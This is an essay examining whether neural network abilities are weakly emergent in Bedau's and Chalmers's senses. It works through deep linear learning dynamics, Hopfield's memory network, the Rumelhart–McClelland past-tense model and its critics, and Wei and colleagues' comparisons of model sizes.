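For a trained network with one input, the simulation is short. It takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion operations for each token. That is far more than a person could do by hand, but the definition does not depend on human limits. Crutchfield's sign is of little use here because the computation ends after a fixed number of layers, so there is no distant future to predict. It becomes more relevant when a model writes a long answer, because the network then runs again for each token.

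Some networks have an obvious shortcut to their output. Suppose one unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, another outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. The sum is always the absolute value of x, so anyone can tell that an input of −17 gives 17 without calculating each unit's output.

If a language model adds correctly, anyone can predict its answer to 347 + 285 without running it, by working out that the sum is 632. Whether this prediction is a derivation depends on how the person knows that the model adds correctly. If they know because it got the last thousand sums right, they are generalising from experience. Bedau excludes such generalisations because a derivation must follow with certainty from the microstates and the rule. If they had instead proved from the weights that the model gets every three-digit sum right, as researchers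 have tried to do for simple tasks in small networks, doing the sum by hand would be a genuine shortcut to the model's answer.

A rough understanding of what a network's layers do isn't enough to predict its output. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys discusses networks that recognise images. Researchers traced the internal activity of such networks back to the pixels, which produced pictures of what each layer represents. They found that an early layer represents edges, the next represents combinations of edges, and so on. Humphreys argues that this step-by-step composition undermines the initial impression of emergence, though he leaves open whether the pictures are readable only because of the method that produced them. The discovery makes image recognition less mysterious, but knowing that a layer responds to edges doesn't tell us whether the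 network will label a particular blurred photograph "cat". To find that out, we may still have to do all the arithmetic.

### Training as the system

For abilities that a network acquires in training, the more important question is whether anyone could derive them without running the training. A capability qualifies as a macrostate because, for a given test and scoring method, the weights determine the result. Havlík points out that hardware rounding can also introduce tiny variations, which would count as external conditions alongside the data and the random seed.

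Simulating a training run is the same as training the network. Havlík therefore suggests that "realisation" would be a clearer word than "simulation". Training GPT-3 required 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would take a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second almost ten years.

Very simple training runs have shortcuts. Consider again the network with a single weight w that learns to double numbers from the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). If the loss is the average squared error and each step is 0.01 times the slope, every step multiplies the distance between w and 2 by about 0.907. A weight that starts at zero is therefore

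w = 2 − 2 × 0.907ᵗ

after t steps. After 50 steps it is about 1.985, and finding that out didn't require 50 updates.

The same is true of a simple language model that ignores context and has only one adjustable number for each token. If the training steps are small enough, the probability of each token approaches its frequency in the data. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the tokens, the model will learn to give it a probability of about 0.05, which anyone could work out by counting tokens. But these networks have no hidden layers, and they do not learn abruptly.

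### Abrupt learning that a formula predicts

Deep linear networks have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, so they can compute only what a single layer could. They learn differently, however, because their weights multiply one another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives formulas for how they learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used these formulas in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) to explain how categories might develop in children.

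In their model, the network is given an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as the ability to fly. The data contain broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, and finer ones, such as birds versus fish. A standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition separates these distinctions and gives each a strength s. Broad distinctions have larger strengths because they account for more of the data.

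The simplest version has one distinction and two weights in a row, w₁ and w₂. Their product, a, measures how much of the distinction the network has learned, and training should bring a up to s. Gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to w₂(s − a) and w₂ in proportion to w₁(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, it follows that

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where t is time and τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The solution is

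a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the value of a at the start. Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the distinction:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Suppose that τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, and that the distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 2 and the distinction between birds and fish a strength of 1. The network has learned half of the first distinction at t ≈ 1.9 and half of the second at t ≈ 3.5. The table compares the percentage of each distinction learned by this network and by a network with only one layer of weights.

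| Time | Two layers, s = 2 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 63 |
| 2 | 60 | 5.2 | 86 |
| 3 | 99 | 29 | 95 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 | 99 |

Learning starts with a plateau because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, and both start near zero. For the distinction with a strength of 2, a initially grows at a rate of only 0.004. As each weight grows, it speeds up the growth of the other, and by the halfway point a is growing at a rate of 2, which is 500 times faster. Learning then slows as the remaining error, s − a, shrinks. A single layer has no plateau at the start because its rate depends only on the remaining error, which is largest then.

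Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau without slowing the rise. If a₀ is one millionth, the halfway point for s = 2 moves from 1.9 to 3.6, but the climb from 10 to 90 per cent still takes 1.1 units of time. The rise can therefore be made arbitrarily short relative to the plateau by reducing a₀.

This learning is abrupt, but anyone with the data and the starting value can calculate when it will happen, and the formula is no harder to use for t = 1,000 than for t = 1. Suddenness therefore does not imply derivation-based weak emergence. This kind of emergence can also occur without suddenness, at least if Bedau is right about 2-2 Life. The top edge of the slime in the earlier example advances at a constant rate, but finding the exact arrangement of cells at step 500 may well require simulation.

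The idealised equation in two weights is itself a system with a microdynamic and a starting state. It produces a plateau and a sudden rise, and the formula solves it exactly, so it is enough for the counterexample. The formula only approximates a real training run, because it assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs, and it treats training as continuous although real updates come in steps. Bedau requires exact derivations, so the formula may not strictly be a shortcut for any run on an actual computer. Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulated linear networks and found it accurate when the starting weights were small.

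Under the same assumptions, the training of larger deep linear networks can also be worked out without tracking individual weights. A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has two million weights, but at most 1,000 strengths describe what it has learned, and each strength follows its own equation. Carroll and Parola count something as emergent if it has a simpler high-level description that evolves by its own rule, in step with the low-level one. Learned distinctions could therefore be emergent on their account for the same reason that they are not weakly emergent on Bedau's.

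Some work extends these results to nonlinear networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* includes simulations of a network with tanh, a common nonlinear function, whose learning curves roughly follow those of linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) develops a theory for networks whose units output zero when their total input is negative, by calculating the training dynamics of linear modules. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the ideal as an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure, covering performance on new examples as well as on the training data. Current results are far from this ideal and do not provide a formula for when a transformer trained on trillions of words will learn to add.

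### Extrapolating from other runs

A scaling law can forecast the loss of a large model before anyone trains it, but it isn't the missing shortcut, because it doesn't derive the loss from the update rule, the starting weights or the training text. Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP has a loss of 4.00 and one trained with 10¹⁹ has a loss of 3.57. A power law through these two points predicts a loss of about 2.54 at 10²² FLOP. A forecaster could do this arithmetic without knowing that the figures came from neural networks.

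This is extrapolation from other runs. A derivation would show what must follow from the large model's own low-level rules and external conditions. A power law that fits every model so far can still be wrong about the next one, which a valid derivation from true premises can't be.

Bedau makes the same distinction for a rule called 3-3 Life, in which a cell is live at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are live now. Every pattern Bedau describes quickly collapses into a few small shapes that stay still or blink. After seeing enough of them, an observer can confidently predict that the next pattern will not grow indefinitely. Bedau still counts the absence of growth as weakly emergent, because the observer learned the regularity by running the rule.

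An ability can be both predictable and weakly emergent. Suppose a team plots the addition scores of ten small models and correctly forecasts that a large one will score 80 per cent. If there is no shorter way to derive that score than running the large model, the ability is still weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

A failed forecast likewise doesn't establish weak emergence. Someone who knew only that the two-layer network above had learned 0.7 per cent of the weaker distinction at t = 1 and 5.2 per cent at t = 2 might draw a straight line and predict 9.7 per cent at t = 3. The forecast would fail because a straight line was the wrong method, whereas the formula gives the true figure of 29 per cent.

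Extrapolation can work even for behaviour that nobody can derive. Bedau's explanation is that some high-level regularities don't depend on the details beneath them. When a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, for example, everyone is late for work whichever cars are in front of them, so we can predict the jam without knowing each car's history. The loss of a language model may be similar, depending on the amounts of data and compute but hardly at all on the particular starting weights. If so, it is easier to forecast than facts that depend on accidents of one run, such as which sums a model gets wrong. How much a given ability depends on such accidents is an empirical question about how much training runs vary.

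Researchers would like to replace the extrapolation with a derivation. Havlík quotes Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted scaling laws for language models in 2020 and compared them to the laws of thermodynamics. They hoped for a theory that would yield the scaling laws the way statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases. Such a theory would be a shortcut to predicting a model's loss, but not necessarily its score on an addition test.

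### Havlík's argument from nonlinearity and sensitivity

Havlík makes the most direct case that the abilities of neural networks are emergent because nobody can derive them. He says that there is no analytical way to infer what a whole model will do from knowledge of every neuron, or to use the training data to predict what it will learn. He compares networks to cellular automata such as the Game of Life, and suggests that the only way to find out what abilities a network will acquire is to train it. He presents this extension of Bedau's idea as a hypothesis. His reasons are that networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to their starting weights.

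The claim about individual neurons could mean that nobody could infer a network's abilities from the behaviour of a single unit in isolation. That is true but shows very little, because Bedau's definition allows a derivation to use the arrangement of the parts. The claim could also assume that knowledge of every neuron includes all the connections and weights. Anyone could then calculate the network's output for any input, so the claim must be that no shorter method exists, which is much more interesting but needs an argument.

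Nonlinearity doesn't supply one. Stephan (2004), in *Phenomenal Emergence*, discusses the logistic map, a nonlinear rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with μx(1 − x) at each step. If μ is between 1 and 3, any starting value strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the single value 1 − 1/μ. If μ is exactly 2, there is even a formula for every step:

xₜ = ½ − ½(1 − 2x₀)^(2ᵗ).

Starting from 0.1, the formula gives about 0.4996 after five steps, the same as applying the rule five times. The training equations of deep linear neural networks also have exact solutions, even though they are nonlinear. The networks' units are linear, but the weights multiply one another, which makes the training equations nonlinear.

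As evidence of sensitivity to starting conditions, Havlík cites an experiment by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen, who found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. Havlík compares this to the butterfly effect in weather. The analogy has some force, since Bedau says that such sensitivity is one source of weak emergence. But even an extremely sensitive system can have a shortcut for deriving its behaviour without running it.

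A network can be very sensitive to its input and still have an output that we can derive without running it. Suppose each layer takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it if it is below one half. Otherwise, the layer subtracts the number from 1 and doubles the result. Two ReLUs per layer (units that turn negative totals into zero) are enough to do this. If the input is 1/7, the layers give 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7, then repeat, so the output of layer 100 is 2/7. For any input x, the output of layer n is twice the distance between 2ⁿ⁻¹x and the nearest whole number. Yet if we increase the input of 1/7 by 10⁻¹⁰, the difference doubles at every layer and is about 0.1 by layer 30.

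Sensitivity to initial conditions makes a system hard to predict for someone who knows its starting state only roughly. Bedau's definition, however, assumes exact knowledge of the external conditions, which is possible for a neural network because a computer can store every starting weight. Stephan also notes that a property can be unpredictable because of chaos and still be reducible to the system's parts.

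The experiment that Havlík cites shows that a tiny change can have as large an effect as a complete change of starting weights, but it does not show that either affects what the model can do. Two runs might end with completely different weights and disagree about many individual inputs, yet produce models that add equally well. The ability to add would then not be sensitive to the change, even though the weights were. In the two-layer linear network, for example, dividing a₀ by ten delays the halfway point for s = 2 by less than 0.6 units of time and does not change the final strength.

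Havlík's reply draws on the dispute over thermodynamics. Some philosophers deny that anyone has derived its laws from statistical mechanics, because the supposed derivations rely on quantities that come from experiment. If the reduction fails even in this famous case, Havlík suggests, we shouldn't expect it to succeed for neural networks. This gives reasonable grounds for pessimism but doesn't prove that the reduction will fail for networks. Physicists can at least explain the pressure of a simple gas by averaging over its molecules, with some assumptions about how they move, without following any particular molecule.

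Havlík's premises therefore don't establish that the abilities of language models are weakly emergent in Bedau's main sense, though the conclusion could still be true. Bedau also recognises a weaker degree of emergence, for properties that could in principle be derived without simulation but in practice require it. Three-digit addition in a large language model appears to meet at least this weaker standard, since nobody has a method for deriving the score from the rules, the data and the seed without training the model. A developer therefore has to train the model, or extrapolate from others, to find out what it can do. This doesn't make the ability unusual, since Bedau regards weak emergence as "the rule rather than the exception" and thinks that even a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules.

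## Early networks and the objection that the behaviour was put in

Chalmers counted the small neural networks of the 1980s among his core examples of emergence. Other researchers suspected that the designers had put the interesting behaviour in themselves, through how they coded the inputs and ordered the examples. Two well-known networks from that decade are small enough that we can tell what came from the designers' choices, what came from the examples, and what was explicit in neither.

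### A memory built from threshold units

In physics, large numbers of simple parts can produce collective behaviour, such as the magnetic domains in iron. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether simple interacting units could likewise produce a useful memory. He wanted a memory that retrieves a whole item from part of it. For example, given "& Wannier, (1941)", it should retrieve the full reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, and ideally it would do so even from the misspelling "Vannier".

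Hopfield's network has N units, each either on (1) or off (0). It has no layers, and the units feed back into one another. At random moments, each unit adds up the strengths of its connections from the units that are on. It switches on if the total is above a threshold, normally zero, and off if the total is below it.

The connection strengths do not come from gradient descent. Hopfield calculates them directly from the patterns he wants to store:

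Tᵢⱼ = Σ (2Vᵢ − 1)(2Vⱼ − 1),

where Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, Vᵢ is the state of unit i in a stored pattern, and the sum runs over all the stored patterns. Each pattern therefore adds 1 to the connection between two units that are in the same state and subtracts 1 if their states differ. No unit has a connection to itself.

Suppose six units store the single pattern 111000. The connections among the first three units have a strength of 1, as do those among the last three, and the connections between the two groups have a strength of −1. The network starts at 110000, with part of the pattern missing. The third unit receives 1 + 1 = 2 and switches on. The last three each receive −2 and stay off. The network has completed the pattern, and no unit will change again.

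Hopfield explains why the network settles by defining a quantity he compares to energy:

E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different units. When the connections are symmetric, no switch can raise E, so the network moves downhill until it reaches a state from which no single switch leads lower. In the example, E falls from −1 to −3.

Stored patterns share the same connections, so they interfere. When a network of N units storing n patterns is in one of those patterns, that pattern pushes each unit towards its correct state with an average strength of N/2, and the other n − 1 patterns add random noise with a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2). For 100 units, the push is 50, while the noise is about 14 with five patterns and 26 with fifteen. In Hopfield's simulations, a network of 100 units almost always recalled five patterns exactly. With fifteen, about half the patterns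 settled with fewer than five units wrong, and the rest ended up in quite different states. He concluded that a network can store about 0.15N patterns before errors become severe.

Hopfield designed this network to work as a memory, using a storage rule that makes the chosen patterns stable. The memory is therefore not emergent under Chalmers's definition 6, which excludes the designer's goals. Hopfield could also estimate how well it would work without a simulation. From the noise calculation, he predicted that a network of 100 units with ten stored patterns would hold a pattern without error about 40 per cent of the time. The simulated figure was 60 per cent.

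Some of the network's other properties are better candidates for weak emergence. Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended in one of the stored patterns, but 10 per cent ended in stable states that he had not stored and that had no obvious meaning. He also overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 patterns. It could not hold any of them, but its units usually switched more slowly at first when it started from one of the 500 than from an unfamiliar pattern, so an observer could use the speed to tell old patterns from new ones.

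### A network that learns the past tense

Children learning English tend to get a few common past tenses right, such as "went", then start to say "goed" or "wented", and eventually return to "went". They can also produce "ricked" as the past tense of an invented verb, "rick". Many linguists took this as strong evidence that children learn a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to show that a network could go through the same stages without containing any statement of a rule. They compare this rule-like behaviour to the regular shape of a honeycomb, which results from balls of wax pressing on each other.

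The network converts the sound of a verb's root into the sound of its past tense. It has no hidden layer. Each of its 460 input units connects to each of its 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero.

Each unit stands for three consecutive features of sound. One of the units that switch on for "came", for example, represents an interrupted consonant (one that blocks the airflow through the mouth) followed by a vowel and another interrupted consonant. The same unit responds to many other words, and no unit stands for a whole word. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on extra units for similar sounds, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over more quickly to others.

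During training, the network compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off when it should be on, the update rule raises the weight from each active input by 1. If the unit is on when it should be off, the rule lowers those weights by 1.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 rounds. The share of irregular verbs fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent between the tenth round and the eleventh.

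The network soon did well on the first ten verbs, but it did worse on the irregular ones when the other 410 were added. From about round 11 to round 30, regularised forms such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than correct forms such as "gave". The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by round 200 the network made almost no errors on the verbs it had been taught.

The dip occurs because all the verbs share one set of weights. Once the larger set of verbs arrives, four in every five push the weights towards adding a regular ending, which overwhelms what the network has learned about "give". After the network gets the regular verbs nearly right, they cause few corrections, and the weights can adjust to the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland demonstrated this in a network with eight inputs and eight outputs. It first learned one regular pattern and one exception, then received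 18 patterns, all regular except that one. After ten rounds it treated the exception as regular, and after 500 it got nearly everything right.

Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the main network on 86 verbs it had never received, 72 of them regular. It set more than 90 per cent of the output units correctly, where chance would give 50 per cent. That score overstates the network's performance, because a word can have most of its features right and still be wrong. When they had it generate whole words, the correct form was the only strong candidate for 48 of the 72 regular verbs. For another 12, another form was also a strong candidate, and for the remaining 12 the correct form was not a strong candidate. The network produced "wept" and "clung" alongside "weeped" and "clinged", but it also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

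### Did the order of the verbs produce the dip?

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, admired the model's precision but rejected the model as an account of how children learn. They listed eight failings, including that it cannot represent certain words, does not master the English past tense, and incorrectly explains why children overregularise.

The explanation is vulnerable because it depends on the order in which the network receives the verbs. The dip starts when the 410 new verbs arrive, and Rumelhart and McClelland attribute its speed to that sudden influx. They admit that their schedule exaggerates the difference between the early and later phases of learning. They also say they designed the learning environment to capture what was needed to produce the three stages, so they were aiming for the dip and used the schedule to produce it.

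In defence of the schedule, they assume that a child can learn the past tense only of verbs already mastered in the present tense. Young children's vocabularies grow very quickly at some point, which would make many verbs available within a short time. But the network's errors also depend on the share of regular verbs, which jumps from 20 to 80 per cent at the moment its vocabulary grows. Only records of children's speech can show whether the same happens in children. If the share rises slowly, or well before they start saying "goed", the explanation could be wrong for children even if it is correct for the network.

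The objection also matters for other claims about abrupt learning. The network's performance changes suddenly within one run, but the suddenness comes from the training data. Someone who saw only a plot of performance over time might attribute it to a reorganisation inside the network.

Pinker and Prince also warn against inferring too much from the absence of visible rules, because a network could implement rules in a form that is hard to recognise. Nobody can easily point to a rule in the network's weights, but the same is true of the circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem-proving program.

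### Did the input coding contain the rule?

Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, argued that models of this kind either have representations based on linguistic rules built into them or mimic the effect of rules through arbitrary features of their design. On this view, the modellers had supplied linguistic structure before training began, so they had not shown that a network can do without it.

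The past-tense network is good evidence for this. The regular ending depends on the verb's last sound: "walk" takes a t sound, "move" takes a d, and "start" takes an extra syllable. A linguist would state the rule in terms of whether that last sound is voiced, meaning the vocal cords vibrate. The network has input units that respond to a voiceless sound at the end of a word, so it doesn't have to learn that voicing and word endings matter. Rumelhart and McClelland say they wanted a code that would give generalisations a natural basis.

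However, a code that makes a rule easy to express doesn't contain the rule. The unit for a final voiceless sound starts with no influence on any output, and the network learns only from the examples to follow that sound with a t. If the same network were trained on an invented language in which verbs ending in a voiceless sound took a d, its weights would change differently. Pinker and Prince themselves object that the model can learn rules found in no human language, which supports this reply. If they are right, the code allows many different rules, and the examples determine which one the network learns.

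The designers did not foresee all of the results. For seven unfamiliar regular verbs, all of which take a t sound in the past tense, the network added two endings, as in "dripted" and "typted". Rumelhart and McClelland called this perhaps their most surprising finding from the unfamiliar verbs, and they knew of no report of it in children. These errors are better candidates for surprise-based weak emergence than the dip, because the designers themselves said they had not expected them.

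Later modellers tried to answer the critics by building better networks. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, revised the model in response to both critiques. As their title implies, the faults of one implementation need not be faults of the whole approach. Daugherty and Seidenberg (1992), in *Rules or Connections?*, described another network that produced regular and irregular forms and generalised well. These results weaken the claim that networks can't do the task, but a critic can ask the same questions about each new network's input code and training set.

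According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, the rule-based account also predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, while the network account predicts that they acquire it gradually. In this debate, an abrupt gain would therefore have counted as evidence for an explicit rule, not for emergence from simple units. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear which side had won, though many areas of language research had absorbed the model's core ideas.

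### Emergence as a substitute for explanation

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer designer Daniel Hillis observes that it would be convenient if intelligence arose from connected neurons as snowflakes arise from water molecules. An engineer could then connect enough artificial neurons and wait for the network to start thinking, without first understanding intelligence. But Hillis objects that the concept of emergence doesn't explain how to build such a network or why it would work. He suspects that some people like the concept for this reason, since not knowing how the parts produce the whole gives them "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

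Hillis still thought an emergent system might provide the foundation for symbolic thought, and he tried to work out what building one would require. From experiments on memorisation, for example, he estimated that an intelligent machine would need about a billion bits of storage, give or take a factor of a hundred.

Language models count against his practical pessimism more than against his point about the concept, since engineers have built very capable systems without first understanding intelligence. But the engineers were guided by gradient descent, large bodies of text and measurements of how loss falls with scale, not by the concept of emergence. Similarly, Hopfield's energy function explains why his network recalls a pattern, and the proportions of regular and irregular verbs explain why the past-tense network produces "gived", so calling either behaviour emergent adds nothing to the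 explanation.

### Order from simple parts and order from data

Krakauer and colleagues make a more recent version of the objection. They distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, as when many molecules form a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system that learns or adapts takes in structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each of a model's weights individually to fit the data, so the model has no obvious structure "for free" like the structure physicists find in a collection of identical atoms.

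They allow that learning systems can be emergent, and their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and the kind of memory that Hopfield built. But they conclude that outward behaviour alone can't establish emergence in such a system, because a behaviour that extensive training has in effect programmed into a network would hardly count as emergent. A claim of emergence must also describe what happens inside the system.

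For a network, the compact, or coarse-grained, description they require would be a few internal variables that predict its behaviour without the individual weights and activations. Hopfield's network shows what this could look like. With five patterns stored in 30 units, a starting state that differed from a stored pattern in at most five units led to the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. To predict this, an observer needs to know which pattern is closest and roughly how far away it is, but not the strength of each connection.

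The past-tense network is a less clear case. The rule "add the regular ending" predicts many of its outputs, but not "membled", and it describes those outputs, not variables inside the network. Rumelhart and McClelland regard rules as only descriptions of the language.

Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger. They don't accept this as evidence of emergence, because ordinary regression can show the same curve. They are more impressed by Guth and Ménard's unpublished finding that the peak in the error coincided with a qualitative change in the statistical pattern of the weights.

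A sudden gain in a model's score is also not enough to show emergence by their standard. They point out that a program may work only when its last component is in place, so completing it produces a jump without any emergence. For example, a procedure that adds three-digit numbers column by column but never carries gets about 30 per cent of sums right, those in which neither the units nor the tens add up to more than 9. With the carrying step, it gets them all right. The improvement is large and abrupt, but anyone who can read the procedure understands it completely.

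They apply these requirements to three claims about language models:

- **Abilities improve sharply with scale.** This claim counts as evidence of emergence only if the abilities are general, new and absent from simpler models, and don't rely on memorised data or other shortcuts. They must also be unexpected given the training data and the model's size. Krakauer and colleagues think nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions.
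- **Models have abilities for which nobody specifically trained them.** This claim depends on the same assumptions, and the contents of the training data are usually unknown.
- **Models form internal models of the world.** They find this claim the most provocative, since it at least concerns what is inside the network. But they doubt how compact the proposed internal models are, including in a well-known network trained on the board game Othello, and how much those models contribute to the network's predictions.

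They find the evidence on all three provocative but incomplete. They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many different problems with a few compact ideas that can be adapted to new purposes. A calculator has many capabilities without being intelligent in this sense, and they think language models have so far shown emergent capabilities at best.

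### Do the data disqualify a network?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that the case for emergence weakens as language contains more information about the world. In the extreme case, a network has a part for every detail of its environment and no simpler internal description of it. This is a good objection to calling memorisation emergent, but it doesn't rule out that learning from data can produce emergence. In their own example of Hopfield's memory, the patterns came entirely from outside the network, but the process that completes them did not come from any one pattern.

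Chalmers's surprise-based definition gives another reason not to treat data as disqualifying. It covers only behaviour that can in principle be deduced from the low-level base. Nobody could deduce the English past tense from 460 input units and an update rule alone, because the same network could learn a different language. The deduction also requires the verbs used in training, so the base has to include the data.

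How surprising the behaviour is depends on whether the observer knows the training data. The units and the update rule alone give no reason to expect "-ed" over any other ending. But someone who also knew that 336 of the 420 verbs were regular would expect the network to use regular endings on new verbs, and someone who knew the training schedule might well foresee the dip. "Dripted" would still surprise most people, as it surprised Rumelhart and McClelland.

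The table shows what each source contributed to the two early networks and to a large language model.

| System | Chosen by the designers | Supplied by the examples | Entered by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's network | Threshold units and the storage rule | The stored patterns | Meaningless stable states; the limit of about 0.15N patterns |
| Past-tense network | Sound features, the update rule and the order of the verbs | 420 verbs with their past tenses | Double endings such as "dripted" |
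| Large language model | Units, connections, objective, update rule and selection of text | Up to trillions of words | Disputed; perhaps a general method of addition |

Dividing the credit for a behaviour between the columns would be a mistake. The past-tense network would not have learned regular endings without the verbs, and it might not have extended those endings to new verbs if the verbs had been encoded differently. A lookup table of the same 420 verbs would have no answer for the 86 unseen ones. Researchers can, however, test how a result depends on each ingredient by changing that ingredient and keeping the others fixed. For instance, if the dip disappears when all 420 verbs are present from the start, the order of presentation was necessary for it.

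The training data undermine Chalmers's "something for nothing" feeling, and a network trained on a vast amount of text may not meet his requirement of simple organisation. Its behaviour can still meet the surprise-based definition if someone who knew what the training data contained would not have expected it.

Rumelhart and McClelland could read through their list of 420 verbs, but nobody has read the trillions of words in a modern language model's training set. So when researchers say that an ability was unexpected, they usually mean that it was unexpected given a rough description of the data, such as "text from the web".

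### From small networks to large ones

The past-tense network, though small, showed that a system with no explicit rule can behave roughly as if it had one, and can make errors on words it previously got right. Such behaviour therefore doesn't require explicit rules. Small networks also allow checks that are difficult in large ones. Rumelhart and McClelland knew that none of the 86 test verbs had been in the training set, whereas the developers of a large model often can't be sure that a test question was absent from its data.

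Showing that something is possible does not show how a large model acquired an ability. GPT-3 has more than 800,000 times as many weights as the past-tense network, and its hidden layers can form representations that the earlier network could not. The two might each extend a pattern to new words, but for quite different reasons.

The training tasks differ too. Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network to produce past tenses by giving it the correct one for each verb. A language model's past tenses are a better candidate for behaviour its designers did not specify, but they are also harder to trace to particular examples.

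The objection about input coding is somewhat weaker for language models. Their designers split text into tokens but do not label the tokens as voiced, regular or past tense, so any such categories must come from training. The objection about data is stronger, because the training text contains grammar books, arithmetic lessons and explanations of the English past tense.

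## Comparisons of models of different sizes

Researchers who want to know when the abilities of a model the size of GPT-3 appeared have mostly compared finished models of different sizes, because hardly anyone can afford to retrain such a model whenever they want to test an idea. Rumelhart and McClelland could do that with their much smaller past-tense network. The dispute over sudden gains began with a comparison of finished models that Wei and colleagues published in 2022.

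### Published scores plotted against compute

Wei and colleagues plotted other teams' published test scores for several families of language models against training compute. A family is a set of models with the same basic design in different sizes. GPT-3, for example, comes in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. In the main comparisons, each model received a prompt with one or more worked examples followed by a new question. The scores therefore also depend on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without a change to the weights.

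The table gives three of their cases.

| Test | Score from guessing | Models near chance | First models well above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | About 0% | Smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOP); LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³ FLOP) |
| MMLU | 25% | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer | The largest model in each family, with 70 to 280 billion parameters (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) |
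| Word in Context | 50% | Every GPT-3 and Chinchilla model | PaLM with 540 billion parameters (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |

The arithmetic test comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks from many researchers. GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model family, both score close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of compute before they improve. At 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored above chance but still got only 8 per cent of three-digit additions right.

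Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 failed this test, its developers suggested that the cause might be its design or its objective of predicting the next token. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a later family of Google models, kept the one-directional design, and its largest model beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. This is unusually good evidence that the gain was surprising, because GPT-3's developers were well informed and had written down their doubts before anyone knew the result.

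The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to make progress on arithmetic. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, even though it had fewer parameters and used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or details of PaLM's design may explain this, but testing every difference would have cost too much.

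Training methods can also greatly change the model size at which a capability appears. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition, the technique started to help at 40 million parameters. The smallest LaMDA model to make progress on the three-digit test from examples in a prompt was about 1,700 times larger.

### Absence and unpredictability

Wei and colleagues infer that if smaller models lack an ability, nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from those models. Their definition therefore combines a claim about the models' abilities with a claim about whether people can forecast them.

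The inference works if the forecaster has only near-zero scores to extrapolate from, but not if the forecaster has better information, such as how close the small models' wrong answers were to being right. Prediction can also fail for an ability that small models already have, for instance if scores fell with size before rising again.

Neither claim includes suddenness. Read literally, the definition covers an ability that starts at zero and improves by the same amount with each larger model. Wei and colleagues mention suddenness only when they describe the graphs, which show jumps in performance as models get larger.

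Wei and colleagues concluded that any formula for deciding when performance is "near chance" would depend on somebody's judgement, so two of them sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. On some tasks performance improved smoothly with model size, on some it jumped, and on others no model beat chance. Another 40 tasks fitted none of these groups, often because they had too few questions. The sorting showed no clear pattern in which tasks had jumps, although jumps might be expected mainly on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Arithmetic and mathematics, where researchers first noticed jumps, had a relatively low share of them.

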